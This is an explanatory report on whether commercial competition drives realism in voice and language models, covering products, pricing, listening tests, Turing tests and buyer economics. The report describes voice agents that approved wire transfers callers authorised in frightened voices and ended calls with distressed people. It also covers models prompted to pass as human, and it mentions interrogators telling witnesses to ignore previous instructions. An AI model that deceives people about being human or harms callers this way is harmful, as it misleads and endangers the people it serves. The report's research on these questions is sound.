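# Commercial incentives and the pace of realism gains in voice and language models

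## The market for voice and language models, and the argument to be tested

Speech synthesis is the production of spoken language by a machine. Its most common form, text-to-speech (TTS) software, turns written text into audio and is used in screen readers, satellite navigation, audiobooks and telephone menus. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The two technologies have grown together in the past few years, and many of the companies that sell them compete for the same customers. A common forecast is that machine voices and conversation will keep getting more realistic, and quickly, because sellers earn more when their models improve and their rivals are improving too. Realism here means the extent to which machine speech or text passes for a person's.

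### How the products work

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) begins its account of text-to-speech with systems that joined recorded fragments of speech, which were dependable but sounded robotic. It then describes statistical models, whose speech was smoother but flat. In 2016 Google's WaveNet showed that a neural network could generate the sound wave itself. Many of the newest designs borrow their method from language models, converting sound into a sequence of whole numbers, called tokens, and training a model to predict the next one.

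Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS is a good example because the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) sets out each step. In the faster of its two designs, a component that compresses sound divides speech into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with 16 numbers, so ten seconds of speech become 2,000 numbers. The first number in each frame roughly represents what the speaker is saying, and the other 15 add detail about how it sounds. The model predicts these numbers from text, frame by frame, and a decoder turns them into a sound wave. The smaller version of the model produces its first audio after 97 milliseconds. The Qwen Team trained the system on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, then on a cleaner selection, and then used human judgements of paired samples to move it towards speech that people prefer. The system can also speak in a particular person's voice, known as voice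 cloning, from a three-second recording.

Voice models build directly on language models. The Qwen Team started from its own Qwen3 text models and credits them with the system's ability to follow a written description of a voice. In *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that this approach has become the most common because, once speech consists of tokens, developers can train and run a speech model with the tools they already have for text. The SII-OpenMOSS Team's *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that combines discrete audio tokens, autoregressive modelling (predicting each token from those before it) and large-scale pretraining. Apart from the use of audio, the same description fits a chatbot's model.

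A voice agent is a system that holds a spoken conversation. According to *DuplexCascade* (2026), most voice agents in use are cascades, in which speech recognition transcribes what the caller says, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech (TTS) speaks it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends this design to those who want to store the transcript, check replies against company policy before anyone hears them, or replace one component at a time. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an account of work at OpenAI, explains that cascades cause delay because the stages run one after another, and lose information because the transcript drops cues such as tone and pacing.

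A direct speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio itself, with no transcript in between. Earlier versions still worked in turns and relied on a small separate program to detect when the caller had finished. If the program responded too soon, it cut the caller off, and if it responded too late, the reply felt sluggish. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has no such program. It is full-duplex, so it processes incoming audio while producing its own. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the model decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call another tool.

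Even GPT-Live relies on a text model. It keeps the conversation going and passes harder questions to a larger model in the background, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. Developers can choose GPT-6 Astra or another company's model instead, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. A system with access to the sound of speech also may not use it. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) reproduces the summary of a study in which Martijn Bartelds, Federico Bianchi and James Zou tested four real-time voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. All four acted on callers' words and ignored how they were spoken. They ended calls with people who were crying but insisted that nothing was wrong, and they approved wire transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices.

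### Who sells them

Specialist voice companies include ElevenLabs, Cartesia, Deepgram and Inworld. ElevenLabs launched its first text-to-speech model in 2022. Its fastest-growing product is now a platform for voice agents, and businesses account for 55% of its revenue, as ElevenLabs (2026) reported in September. The specialists make their own speech recognition and voices, but their standard agents run on another company's language model. The *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI products, shows that as of July 2026 the standard agents of ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Inworld used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Deepgram's used OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini. The specialists therefore buy a central part of their product from firms that compete with them in selling voices.

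Those firms are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Google sell access to text models, voice models and finished assistants. Voice is one feature among many for them, but it has a very large audience. In July 2026, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features such as Voice and Dictation.

Cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and, again, Google, rent out computing and offer speech as one service among hundreds. They tend to keep selling old voices alongside new ones. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* still lists WaveNet voices as well as newer ones that the company advertises as powered by its language models. The DAISY Consortium's *AI Text To Speech Cost Comparison*, which calculates the cost of voicing a book, found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered comparable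 services at almost identical prices.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked 92 text-to-speech (TTS) models by Elo scores, which are computed from listeners' blind votes between pairs of clips. Fifteen of the models had open weights, and the best of these, Fish Audio S2 Pro, ranked 20th. Fish Audio still earns money from the model by charging customers who would rather not run it themselves. Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS under a licence that permits free commercial use, but it sells access to Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, which ranked second, without publishing the weights.

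### How sellers charge

Providers traditionally price TTS per thousand or per million characters of input text. A million characters is about two average novels by the DAISY Consortium's estimate, or about 20 hours of speech at the 825 characters a minute that Artificial Analysis assumes in its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. For models that work in tokens, providers often charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. For voice agents, they usually charge per minute of conversation. The table gives examples from November 2026, from Google Cloud's price list, ElevenLabs' price page and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The last column converts the TTS prices to a common unit using Artificial Analysis' speaking rate and Google's figure of 25 audio tokens a second.

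| Product | List price | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Google WaveNet voices (TTS) | $4 per million characters | $0.003 of speech |
| Google Chirp 3 HD (TTS) | $30 per million characters | $0.025 of speech |
| ElevenLabs v4 (TTS) | $80 per million characters | $0.066 of speech |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | $9 per million audio tokens until the end of 2026, then $18; text input extra | $0.014 of speech, then $0.027 |
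| OpenAI GPT-Live-1 (voice agent) | $0.05 per minute | $0.05 of conversation, background model extra |
| ElevenLabs Realtime v1 (voice agent) | $0.08 per minute | $0.08 of conversation, language model extra |

OpenAI bills GPT-Live by the second, and its guidance on costs counts the time when the caller is speaking, when both sides are silent and when the background model is working, so a billed minute of conversation can contain less than a minute of synthetic speech. Both agents in the table also have separate prices for talking and thinking, and the price of thinking can vary greatly. OpenAI's standard rate for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a hundred times the rate for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

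Subscriptions bundle these units into a monthly fee. ElevenLabs' voice-agent plans range from $6 a month for 75 minutes of calls to $990 for 12,375 minutes, and customers on the larger plans pay $0.08 for each extra minute. Consumers mostly see only the fee. When GPT-Live-1 launched, it became the standard voice model for ChatGPT's paying subscribers, and free users got a smaller model.

Companies that sell subscriptions often report annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is their current subscription and contract income expressed as a yearly rate. A customer who takes the $990-a-month plan immediately adds $11,880 to ARR, though the seller has received only one month's fee. In a fast-growing company, ARR is therefore much higher than the money received over the past year, and it falls if customers cancel. Charges by the minute or the character fit the definition less well, because the customer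 hasn't committed to spending anything next month. ARR also combines price and volume. ElevenLabs reported that the ARR of its agents platform more than tripled between February and September 2026, while weekly conversations also tripled, to over 15 million. Such growth reflects many more customers or much heavier use, and gives little evidence about whether anyone pays more for a better voice.

### The argument in four premises

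The forecast that competition will make machines sound and converse like people needs four things to be true.

1. Buyers pay for better models. A seller whose model improves can win customers, charge more, or both.
2. Rivalry forces sellers to reinvest in quality. A seller that pockets the money loses its customers to one that spends it on the next model.
3. Sellers can turn money into quality. Spending on researchers, data and computing yields better models.
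4. The quality that sells includes realism. Part of what buyers reward is speech or conversation that passes for a person's.

Therefore realism will improve quickly for as long as the four hold.

Sellers describe the same loop. ElevenLabs, for example, writes that better models reach its customers immediately and that feedback from their use helps it refine those models, so customers supply information as well as money. This is the company's own account, from an announcement of its new $22 billion valuation, but it shows how the premises are supposed to connect, with each starting where the previous one ends.

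The argument can fail at any of these connections. Buyers might settle for a voice that is good enough and choose the cheapest. Competition might push prices so low that sellers have nothing left to reinvest, or one seller might get so far ahead that it has no need to. Each further dollar might buy less improvement than the last. Or buyers might care more about speed, accuracy and reliability than about whether the voice sounds human, in which case models would get better every year without getting more realistic. Any of these failures would remove the commercial reason to expect more realism, though university groups and publishers of free models may go on improving voices for reasons of their own.

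The premises also don't establish that realism rises "quickly". Suppose sellers spend *M* dollars a year on quality, each dollar buys *q* units of quality, and each unit of quality brings *r* units of realism. Realism then rises by *M* × *q* × *r* units a year. The premises about buyers and rivalry concern *M*, and the other two amount to the claim that *q* and *r* are greater than zero. Together they imply that realism rises, but not how fast, because *M* can be enormous while *q* is tiny. Judging the pace requires a unit of realism, measurements from at least two dates, and another rate of change for comparison. The room left for improvement also matters, because a test that counts how often listeners mistake a machine for a person can register little further gain once they can only guess.

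## What realism means and how it is measured

Researchers measure realism in several ways, and the same voice can rate as realistic on one measure and unrealistic on another. This is partly because people use "realism" to mean at least five different qualities.

Naturalness is freedom from audible faults, such as a pause in the wrong place, a flat melody or a metallic tone. Human-likeness is how much listeners think a voice sounds like a real person. Most faults make a voice sound less human, so the two usually rise together. But people hesitate and stumble when they talk, so a faultless reading can sound artificial. Many researchers don't separate the terms. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to rate how real each voice sounded from 0 to 100, and they treat naturalness as nearly the same as realness.

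A machine voice is indistinguishable from a person's if listeners who sort recordings into human and machine do no better than guessing, whatever they think of the voice. The result holds only for those listeners, recordings and conditions. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that listeners could not tell AI voices from real ones even after brief training, but that after the training their brains responded differently to the two. The recordings therefore still differed in ways the listeners had not learned to use.

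Speaker similarity is how closely a cloned voice resembles the voice of the person it copies. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested it separately from whether the voice sounded real. They cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool, played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, and asked whether both clips had the same speaker. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs containing a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and correctly identified 61% of the clones as machine-made, so a clone can sound like a particular person and still be recognized as a clone.

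Preference is the choice a listener would make between voices. For voice agents, the relevant kind is conversational preference, which is whom a listener would rather talk to, whether or not the voice sounds human. People can think well of a voice that doesn't sound human to them. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners gave ElevenLabs voices that were not copied from a specific person an average of 45 out of 100 for realness, against 64 for recordings of people. They found the artificial voices slightly more trustworthy, at 58 against 54.

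### Ratings and comparisons with a recording

The simplest common test produces a mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate a clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and researchers average the ratings. A 4 has no fixed meaning, so listeners tend to adjust their ratings to the range of clips they hear, and the same voice can score lower when the others are better. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that the scores vary widely and depend on context. A voice that scores 4.5 in one experiment is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 4.3 in another.

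In comparative tests, listeners judge recordings against each other. For a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), they hear two versions of a sentence, typically a machine's and a person's, and rate one against the other, usually from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). An average of zero means they found the two equally good. In a MUSHRA test ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), listeners compare several versions of a sentence with a labelled reference recording and score each version from 0 to 100. Researchers hide a second copy of the reference among the versions, normally with a deliberately degraded one (the anchor), to check that listeners are using the scale sensibly.

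These tests help developers choose between versions of a system. Developers also use them to claim that a system matches human quality, but the tests are weaker evidence for that. A system can match a dull recording without sounding much like a person in conversation. Listeners may also reward clean audio or closeness to the reference, and pay little attention to small signs that a machine is speaking.

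### Blind votes between models

Artificial Analysis bases its Speech Arena ranking on blind votes in which listeners compare two clips of the same text and choose the one they prefer. They must play a minimum portion of each clip and can't declare a tie. One version of the arena uses the voices each provider offers. In another, every model clones the same professionally recorded voices, so that a model can't win merely because listeners like its speaker.

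Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo scores by finding the set of ratings that makes the observed votes most probable. The gap between two models' ratings gives the chance *P* that a listener prefers the higher-rated one:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 24 points, 10^(−24/400) is about 0.87, so *P* is 1/1.87, or about 53%. Listeners would choose the lower-rated model almost as often as the higher-rated one. For a gap of 127 points, 10^(−127/400) is about 0.48, so *P* is 1/1.48, or about 68%. That lead can look large on a leaderboard, but the lower-rated model would still win about a third of the votes.

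Only the differences between Artificial Analysis scores are meaningful, because it fixes one model at 1000 and places the others relative to it. Adding 500 points to every score would not change any prediction. The method it describes compares models only with each other, not with human recordings, so the scores can't show how far any model is from a person. The ranking would be the same whether the top model was barely distinguishable from a human speaker or obviously artificial. Adding human recordings to the comparisons would show that distance. If listeners preferred the person to the top model in 60% of pairs, for instance, the person would score about 70 points higher. The scores would still measure preference, though, and listeners could prefer one of two equally human voices for its pace or warmth.

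### The human fooling rate

Varadhan and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, the human fooling rate, in August 2025. Listeners hear one clip at a time and say whether a person or a machine produced it. A system's rate is the percentage of all answers about its clips that are "human".

The researchers recruited 135 native speakers of American English, who gave more than 30,000 ratings across the experiments. Listeners had to hear each clip to the end. The researchers asked them to wear headphones and listed faults to listen for, including robotic tone, odd pauses and misplaced emotion, so they were more suspicious than someone answering a phone. Every system had to imitate a voice from a sample recording.

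The first experiment used voices from three widely used collections of recordings, mostly of people reading aloud. On average, listeners judged the human recordings to be human 74% of the time and clips from the five open systems to be human between 32% and 51% of the time. StyleTTS2, the best of the five, had a published CMOS of +0.28 on one of the collections, meaning that listeners in that earlier test slightly preferred it to the human recording. On the same collection, 61% of listeners in the experiment by Varadhan and colleagues judged StyleTTS2 to be human, compared with 78% for the human recordings.

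A second experiment used expressive conversational speech by professional actors and added two commercial systems, PlayHT and ElevenLabs. Listeners also gave MUSHRA scores.

| Source of the clip | Taken for human | MUSHRA score |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71.5% | 85.4 |
| Human recording | 70.7% | 74.8 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 69.9% | 80.4 |
| F5-TTS (open) | 50.3% | 70.8 |
| GPT-SoVITS (open) | 44.6% | 68.2 |
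| XTTS (open) | 41.8% | 76.6 |
| StyleTTS2 (open) | 38.6% | 71.2 |
| VoiceCraft (open) | 30.5% | 49.0 |

Each fooling rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the test found no difference between the commercial systems and the actors. Listeners accepted the human recordings as human 20 points more often than they accepted F5-TTS, so its 50.3% fooling rate, though close to chance, doesn't mean they couldn't tell it from a person.

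XTTS is the clearest example of how measures can conflict. It scored higher than the human recording on MUSHRA but fooled listeners only 41.8% of the time. Varadhan and colleagues suggest that raters in comparative tests reward similarity to the reference. That can explain a score close to the recording's but not a higher one, because nothing is more similar to the recording than the recording itself. The result fits better with their other suggestion, that listeners can rate audio quality highly and still notice small traces of synthesis when asked to look for a machine.

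To find those traces, the researchers asked 15 listeners which faults led to their verdicts on one actor's voice. The listeners complained of a digital-sounding voice in 36% of the open systems' clips, unnatural pauses in 23% and flat delivery in 21%. For the commercial systems, the figures were 9%, 7% and 5%, close to those for the human recordings. Further training on about 40 hours of the actors' speech raised VoiceCraft's fooling rate from 30.5% to 43.5%, but F5-TTS's only from 50.3% to 52.2%. The test is also faster than MUSHRA, taking listeners about 24 seconds per clip instead of 42.

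### Why listening experiments disagree

Three of these studies use ElevenLabs' voices, with very different results. Barrington and colleagues report the share of clones that listeners detected, so the share taken for human is 100% minus that figure.

| Experiment | ElevenLabs voices taken for human | Human recordings taken for human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 39% | 67% | 28 points |
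| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 58% | 62% | 4 points |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | 41% | 81% | 40 points |
| Lavan and colleagues, both kinds together: clones | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Lavan and colleagues, both kinds together: generic | 39% | 72% | 33 points |
| Varadhan and colleagues, clones | 70% | 71% | 1 point |

Differences in how the recordings were prepared probably explain much of the spread. Barrington and colleagues made each clone from a speaker's first two recorded answers and left the human clips much as the speakers had recorded them at home. The six clips that every listener classified correctly were all human, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. Lavan and colleagues gave the cloning tool about four minutes of speech per person, then removed breaths and noise from both the human and artificial clips. This allowed a fair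 comparison of the voices themselves, but it also removed some of the evidence that a speaker is human.

Measured realism also depends on the type of speech. In Barrington and colleagues' main experiment, listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. Most of the longer clips were unscripted, so the researchers could not confidently separate the effect of length from that of scripting. Either way, an experiment on single sentences read aloud will tend to make machines look more realistic than one on spontaneous speech.

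Lavan and colleagues also found that the other voices in a test can change how listeners judge a recording. Listeners called the same 40 human recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when they were clones, perhaps because the convincing clones made them doubt every voice. Fooling rates from different experiments therefore aren't directly comparable, and even the gap between the fooling rate and the rate for human recordings is comparable only if the test conditions are similar. Results also vary with the listeners. In one experiment covered in the survey by Sun and colleagues, native speakers were better at spotting fakes than non-native speakers, and older people were worse than younger ones.

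*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) shows how scoring can affect a headline figure. In the study, 22 listeners in the United States heard 16 clips of two PlayHT AI voices and two men recruited online reading the opening of a scam call, such as a warning about a bank account. Listeners could answer "unsure", but the researchers counted that as wrong. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as reliably worse than guessing. Someone who was unsure about a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would get the same score. The researchers also estimated how well listeners separated AI voices from human ones, allowing for any habit of answering "human", and the result was near zero. That supports the conclusion that these listeners could not tell the voices apart, but not that they did worse than chance.

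"Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight machine clips, and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. The researchers had written "uh" and "um" into every script, and listeners took hesitations as a sign of a person and flat or very smooth delivery as a sign of a machine. Some of the confusion may come from how unconvincingly people read aloud, since there were only two human readers, both working from a script.

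Detection tasks can also miss differences that listeners notice. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 people mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. Their accuracy on wholly synthetic clips was below chance, though marking nothing in effect meant calling a clip authentic. The same people still rated synthetic and authentic speech differently on how mechanical or expressive the voices sounded. The reverse happened with XTTS, which listeners rated favourably but identified as a machine when asked a yes-or-no question, so it is safer to judge a voice on both ratings and detection.

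### Turing tests of language models

The equivalent measure for text is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. He began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the woman as often. *Who are you?* (2026) traces the figures of five minutes of questioning and a 70% success rate for the interrogator to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, though people often treat them as his pass mark.

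Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the now-standard version of the Turing test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released results in 2025 and later added a longer experiment. An interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then decides which is the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judges it to be the person. Since exactly one of the two is human, a win rate of 50% means parity, and the test doesn't need the separate human baseline that single-clip voice tests require.

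The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online recruitment service. They played 1,023 five-minute games, with a median of eight messages per game. Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

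| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |

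Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human in 73% of games, far more often than they chose the actual human. Strict indistinguishability would give a rate near 50%. GPT-4.5 was still statistically distinguishable from the human partners, since an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of those games. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of a person, and a machine can match that idea better than many people do.

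The 15-minute experiment addressed the objection that five minutes is too short. The 205 participants exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute conversations, and still could not reliably pick out the person. The researchers don't know whether an hour, a cash reward or practice with feedback would change that.

Other researchers have since tried different settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another. Participants sometimes took models for people, though human habits remained partly recognisable. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to do worse than models had done in English, because training data contains less Finnish and everyday spoken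 Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. After at least three questions each, 17 of the 36 judges identified the person, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if judges identified it no more accurately than chance, and it passed. However, the sample is so small that the judges' true accuracy could be about two-thirds, and the study did not include a weak program like ELIZA to test whether the judges could identify a machine at all. Half of the judges looked first at language, such as slang or a missing comma. The study's most useful finding is that verdicts based on language were wrong much more often than right. The model had learned to write casually, so judges could no longer use casual writing to identify a person.

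### Passing for a person and general capability

Jones and Bergen's results show only a loose connection between how capable a model is and how easily it passes for a person. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but without a persona it won no more often. GPT-4.5's overall win rate was 36% without a persona and 73% with one, although the model was the same. The newer GPT-5 did not extend the lead over Llama. Among Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 finished 11 points ahead of Llama in the short games, and GPT-5 finished four points ahead in the long ones. Different people took part and the differences are small for samples of this size, but there is no sign that a stronger model automatically seems more human.

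The interrogators' questions help to explain why. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators often took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human, and verdicts that cited a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. A model can therefore lose by answering a hard question correctly. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either.

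General capability is the ability to do many kinds of task well, including long and difficult ones. A short chat samples very little of that, and Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures human-likeness rather than intelligence. Some capability is still necessary, since ELIZA failed and a model has to follow the conversation and keep its persona consistent. Knowing which persona to adopt is a further skill. In UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models could appear human but were less able to work out what that took. The Finnish test gives some reason to think this has changed, because Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own role instructions and added only a rule about the length of its answers.

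Because instructions matter, the realism of a text model is also partly its seller's decision. Jones and Bergen point out that a model with no prompt would fail the test trivially, for example by saying that it is an AI. A company could make its assistant pass for a person more often by changing the instructions, at almost no cost and without training a better model. It could also train a much better model and still keep an assistant that nobody would mistake for a person.

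## Why buyers pay for better voices and better models

Sellers have little commercial reason to build a better model if customers won't pay more for it. How much customers will pay for an improvement depends on what it allows them to do, since few want a synthetic voice for its own sake. A publisher wants an audiobook that people will finish, and a phone company wants to solve its callers' problems cheaply.

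### Reservation quality

In economics, a buyer's reservation price is the most they will pay for a product. By analogy, their reservation quality is the lowest quality at which they would use it, even for free. Users of screen readers and satellite navigation accepted robotic synthetic voices because they mainly needed to understand the words, but a publisher of novels needs a much better voice.

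Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies might buy a voice and that they score its quality out of 100. Fifty can use a voice that scores 60, another 50 need at least 70, another 700 need 75, and the last 200 need 95. A seller that improves its voice from 60 to 70 gains 50 potential customers. The next five points bring in 700, and the 19 points after that bring in nobody. In general, if *F*(*q*) is the share of *N* potential buyers whose minimum is *q* or lower, an improvement from *q*₁ to *q*₂ adds this many potential buyers:

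N × [F(q₂) − F(q₁)]

The gain from a better voice or model depends on how many buyers have a minimum quality requirement that falls between the old level and the new one. A small improvement can therefore make a whole new use possible, even though a large one sometimes adds none.

Most products also have to meet several minimum standards at once. A voice agent has to hear the caller correctly, give the right answer, reply promptly and sound acceptable. A better voice won't sell more agents while they still mishear account numbers. But once speech recognition and language models are good enough, a voice that has existed for years can suddenly be worth much more. Language models used on their own have thresholds too. If checking a model's work takes longer than doing the job by hand, the model saves no time, but a modest gain in accuracy can make it worth paying for.

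### What each use needs from a voice

An audiobook listener may spend ten hours with one voice, long enough for a flat melody or a repeated misplaced stress to become tiresome. The narrator also has to make characters sound different and follow the mood of a scene. Speed hardly matters, because the publisher produces the audio in advance and can redo a bad sentence. The price of the software hardly matters either, since an average novel costs about $40 to voice at ElevenLabs' list price of $80 per million characters. The obstacle is that people may not listen to the end, which makes audiobooks one of the uses where realism matters most.

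Besides sounding human, a dubbed voice should resemble the original actor's, fit the time available and match the emotion on the actor's face. Viewers can compare the voice with the person they see on screen.

Games need voices with a wide emotional range, including shouts and whispers, and often thousands of lines of dialogue. Studios can prepare fixed lines in advance, but a character who answers whatever the player says needs speech generated immediately. The studio then has to consider the cost per minute, because it may sell a game once and pay for years of conversation. A convincing human voice may be the wrong choice for some characters, such as robots or monsters.

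The quality a telephone agent needs depends on who made the call. People who ring about a lost bank card have a reason to put up with an artificial voice if it fixes the problem, but those who answer a sales call have almost no reason to stay, so the first few seconds matter much more. The difficulty also changes during a call. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), an agent modelled on recordings of top salespeople was competitive with humans in routine parts of a call but worse at complex persuasion. A company could therefore use such an agent to open calls and answer standard questions well before it could trust the agent to overcome a customer's doubts.

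Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. The voice has to be one users want to keep hearing, but it doesn't have to deceive them, because they know they are talking to software. Conversational preference is the closest measure of this appeal. Warmth, memory and a consistent character probably matter as much as the sound. Cost is a serious limit, because companions invite long conversations. At $0.08 a minute, an hour a day comes to $144 a month before the cost of the language model.

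### What a call centre would pay

A worked example shows how quality affects the price a buyer will accept. All the numbers are invented. A call centre pays $0.60 for each minute of a human worker's time, and its calls last five minutes, so a call costs $3. It is considering a voice agent, but some callers will hang up on the agent after a minute. The centre then has a person call them back, at a cost of $3, and loses an average of $4 in future business because they are annoyed. If *p* is the agent's price per minute and *h* is the share of callers who hang up, the average cost of a call is:

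5p(1 − h) + h(p + 3 + 4)

The first part is the cost of calls that the agent completes, and the second is the cost of those it loses. The centre saves money only if the total is below $3. Setting it equal to $3 and solving for *p* gives the highest price the centre could accept:

p = (3 − 7h) / (5 − 4h)

| Callers who hang up | Highest acceptable price per minute |
|---|---|
| 50% | None: the centre would lose money even with a free agent |
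| 40% | $0.06 |
| 30% | $0.24 |
| 20% | $0.38 |
| 10% | $0.50 |
| 0% | $0.60 |

The centre would pay nothing for an agent that loses about 43% of callers, so that is its reservation quality. Improvements are worth the most when an agent is only slightly better than this. Reducing hang-ups from 40% to 30% quadruples the highest price the centre would pay, while reducing them from 10% to zero raises it by only a fifth.

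If several companies sell suitable agents, the centre won't pay the highest price it would accept, but it can still have good reason to pay extra for the best one. Suppose one agent costs $0.10 a minute and loses 20% of callers, for an average cost of $1.82 a call. A rival that loses only 15% could charge $0.175 a minute and leave the centre no worse off. The better agent is worth 75% more per minute, even though both are far above the minimum. Competition removes this premium only when rivals become equally good or when further improvements stop changing what callers do.

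The calculation is the same whether callers stay on the line because the voice sounds human, because it answers faster, or because they have heard it can issue refunds.

### What the sellers earn

Company revenue shows that customers are spending much more on voice products. ElevenLabs' annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose from $350 million at the end of 2025 to more than $500 million by May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue*. Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, gives a company figure of $600 million for September and a figure of $700 million for November. The November figure comes from one person who spoke to Bloomberg, and ElevenLabs declined to comment. If it is right, ARR doubled in eleven months.

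ElevenLabs' earlier history fits the idea of reservation quality only loosely. As Dina (2026) reports in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, chief executive Mati Staniszewski dates the company's first human-sounding model to early 2023. ElevenLabs then took about 20 months to reach $100 million in ARR, ten more to reach $200 million and another five to reach $300 million. A voice good enough for narration could have opened that market first, and better language models could later have opened the larger market for agents. But many young companies grow faster as they hire salespeople and become better known, so the timing alone can't show that quality thresholds caused the acceleration.

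Large organisations have driven much of the recent growth. ElevenLabs (2026) reports that they accounted for 55% of revenue in September 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. ARR was roughly $200 million in September 2025, according to Staniszewski's timeline. If the revenue shares also apply to ARR, business from large organisations grew about fourfold in a year, from $80 million to $330 million, while business from other customers slightly more than doubled.

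ElevenLabs' customers include Stripe, Deutsche Telekom, the insurer Admiral and the governments of Ukraine and Greece. The company says its agents handle tasks such as refunds, insurance renewals and medical appointments. The agents hold 15 million conversations a week, which at the list price of $0.08 a minute would bring in about $62 million a year for each minute of average conversation length. ElevenLabs has launched ten million agents, which average only 1.5 conversations a week each, so most of the traffic must come from a small share of them. Many of the others may be experiments that customers have abandoned.

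ElevenLabs also reports that voice agents resolve its customers' issues 31% faster than text-chat agents. The figure comes from an analysis of existing customers, so people may have phoned about different problems from those they typed.

Frontier developers earn far more than ElevenLabs. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its preliminary figure of $16.8 billion was up 45% from the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, more than 70 times ElevenLabs' reported ARR. These totals cover everything the companies sell, including text, so they show demand for capable models much more than demand for realistic voices.

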